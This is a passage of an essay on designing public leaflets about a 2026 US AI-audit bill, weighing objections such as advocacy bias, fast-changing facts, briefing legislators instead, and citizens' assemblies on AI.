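### Is choosing the decision already a form of advocacy?

A leaflet about audits implies that audits are reasonable to discuss. Someone who wants a total ban would say that it makes a feeble measure look like the main option, and someone who wants no regulation would say that it presents a non-issue as a civic duty. Both have a point, because choosing which decision to address always steers attention. The essay by Morgan and Fischhoff says that risk communication seeks to "inform decisions, not manipulate them", but that aim doesn't solve the problem.

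Designers can reduce steering by letting the audience help choose the topics. If most of the people they interview ask about a ban, the leaflet should cover the ban. Opponents and supporters of the bill can both read the draft before it goes out, and the publisher can say who paid for it. The randomised test with two versions of the clause adds a check that ordinary advocacy never faces. Some steering will remain, but an organisation that waited for a neutral topic before printing anything would leave the subject to the super PACs.

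### What if the facts are out of date within weeks?

This is a serious practical objection. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. On 19 November, 17 weeks later, Trahan published an outline that reversed the bill's effect on stricter state laws. A leaflet printed in August would have been wrong about the top-ranked fact by the time many people read it. Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, so describing the bill as bipartisan could become inaccurate too. A full mental-models study, with interviews and rounds of testing, can easily take longer than 17 weeks.

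Questions about a bill stay useful much longer than their answers. For both the July text and whatever the sponsors introduce in January, it helps to ask whom the bill covers, who picks the inspectors, what happens after a bad report, and whether a state can go further. Researchers could do the slow interviews once, to learn which questions people need and where they go wrong, and an editor could then update the answers in an afternoon. The printed part would list the questions, with the answers on a dated web page.

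### Is one letter worth the trouble of learning?

Reading the leaflet isn't worth it on self-interest alone. As we saw earlier, even perfect knowledge of which side to take would be worth less than a cent to the person who writes. The designer has to accept that many people will ignore the leaflet and be right to do so.

The leaflet is still worth printing for people who already plan to write. They have decided to spend half an hour for the sake of others, and five more minutes reading it could keep them from arguing for the wrong side. This is a good reason to keep the text short and to put it where they will find it, such as next to a campaign's contact form. Because the leaflet can be useful to these people even if few others respond, a low response from the general public is weak evidence about whether it works.

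### Don't people have a right to know, even if they can do nothing?

A cancer patient has a right to know her diagnosis even when no treatment is left. A method that includes only facts relevant to a decision seems not to account for that right, and a government could abuse the method to withhold bad news by claiming that the public had no use for it.

American law partly separates the right to information from any particular choice. Merz describes laws that require employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals, and factories to publish what they release. The idea is that workers and neighbours will act on this information, alone or together. If they neither leave nor press the managers to cut emissions, their inaction may imply consent. That reasoning is doubtful for a worker who can't afford to quit. It fails for AI catastrophe, because nobody can move away from it, so people who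 hear a warning and do nothing have not agreed to the risk.

I think this objection correctly identifies a limit of the method. Decision-relevance is a good rule for choosing what goes on the first page, where space is scarce, but it shouldn't restrict what the public may see at all. Under the Oregon approach, the doctor gives the short version to everyone and the full one to anybody who asks. For AI, the full version should include the worst estimates, even though they come with no action for readers to take.

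### Would it be better to write for officials and company staff?

Officials and employees make more of the decisions that affect the risk. Earlier we assumed a 1% chance that a House member's vote decides whether a bill like this passes the House, and a 10% chance that it then becomes law. So the member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the bill becomes law, about 1,800 times the chance we estimated for a caller. If a briefing helps one undecided member as much as the leaflet helps each caller, it has the same expected effect as 1,800 leaflets that people read and act on.

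Members of Congress also face choices that constituents don't. They can co-sponsor the bill, which had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by mid-November according to Crowell & Moring, or rewrite the clause on who pays the auditor. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to assess incidents quickly for Congress. Members need different facts from constituents, including which provisions could survive a veto threat and a filibuster. They also need to know how many qualified assessors exist, because the bill's strictest requirement does not take effect until a year after the government has licensed one with room for a client. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

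Our table omits the most important fact for an employee of a frontier developer. The bill would set up a confidential channel through which a company or any member of the public could report a serious incident, but *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for dropping the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft. An engineer deciding whether to report a fault needs to know about both the channel and the dropped protections, since that could change her decision.

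Briefing officials may add little, because they already hear from lobbyists, who are good at supplying whichever facts suit them. Even a legislator who understands a bill perfectly may still vote as her district wants. If nobody informs the district, she has to either ignore her voters or follow their guess.

### Do citizens' assemblies solve the problem?

Another option is a citizens' assembly. The organisers invite people by lottery, aim for a group that resembles the population, and give its members several days with experts before they vote on recommendations. This addresses the main weakness of a contributory decision, which is that one person's choice is unlikely to change the outcome. If 99 members vote and the other 98 are each equally likely to go either way, any one member has about a 1 in 12 chance of casting the deciding vote, so she has good reason to learn who pays the auditor.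 She also has time to hear the long account of how AI might take over and to question its author.

Her vote matters only if someone acts on the result. The best precedent is Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its near-total ban on abortion. The government held a referendum on the question the following year, and 66% of voters agreed. France's climate assembly of 150 citizens had less effect because the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of its proposals.

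Assemblies on AI have so far been more modest:

| Assembly | Who took part | What came of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' juries on explaining AI decisions, Coventry and Manchester, 2019 | 36 people, in two five-day juries | They preferred accuracy to explanations in medicine, but cared at least as much about explanations in hiring and criminal justice |
| People's Panel on AI, London, 2023 | 11 people, who followed the events around Britain's AI Safety Summit | Seven recommendations, including a global body to govern AI and a continuing role for citizens |
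| Community forum on chatbots, 2023, by Meta with Stanford University | 1,545 people in four countries, meeting online | Participants became somewhat more positive about AI |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people, over three weekends | Nine messages for the European Union's future policy |

The juries are the most encouraging of these because their members wanted different things from AI in different settings and could give reasons, which is what a decision-focused designer hopes to see. The chatbot forum's results suggest that learning about AI needn't make people more alarmed, though Meta sponsored the forum and catastrophe was not its topic.

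None of the four groups had to make a hard choice about frontier developers, such as whether to accept slower medical progress in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. The London panel's subject was the closest, but its 11 members couldn't represent a country, and recommending a global body was easy because they didn't have to say what it would forbid. None of the groups had an Irish-style promise that a parliament or the voters would take up its conclusions. Members of the Belgian panel knew they were giving advice and could reasonably wonder whether anyone would take it.

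Organisers also have to choose the question, the speakers and the briefing papers, so the complaint about advocacy applies to assemblies as much as to leaflets, and perhaps more, since a biased speaker has a whole weekend to persuade the members. And an assembly informs only its members. Everyone else gets a short summary of what 60 strangers concluded and has to decide how much to trust it. Irish voters had to do that too, but they could then vote on the question themselves.
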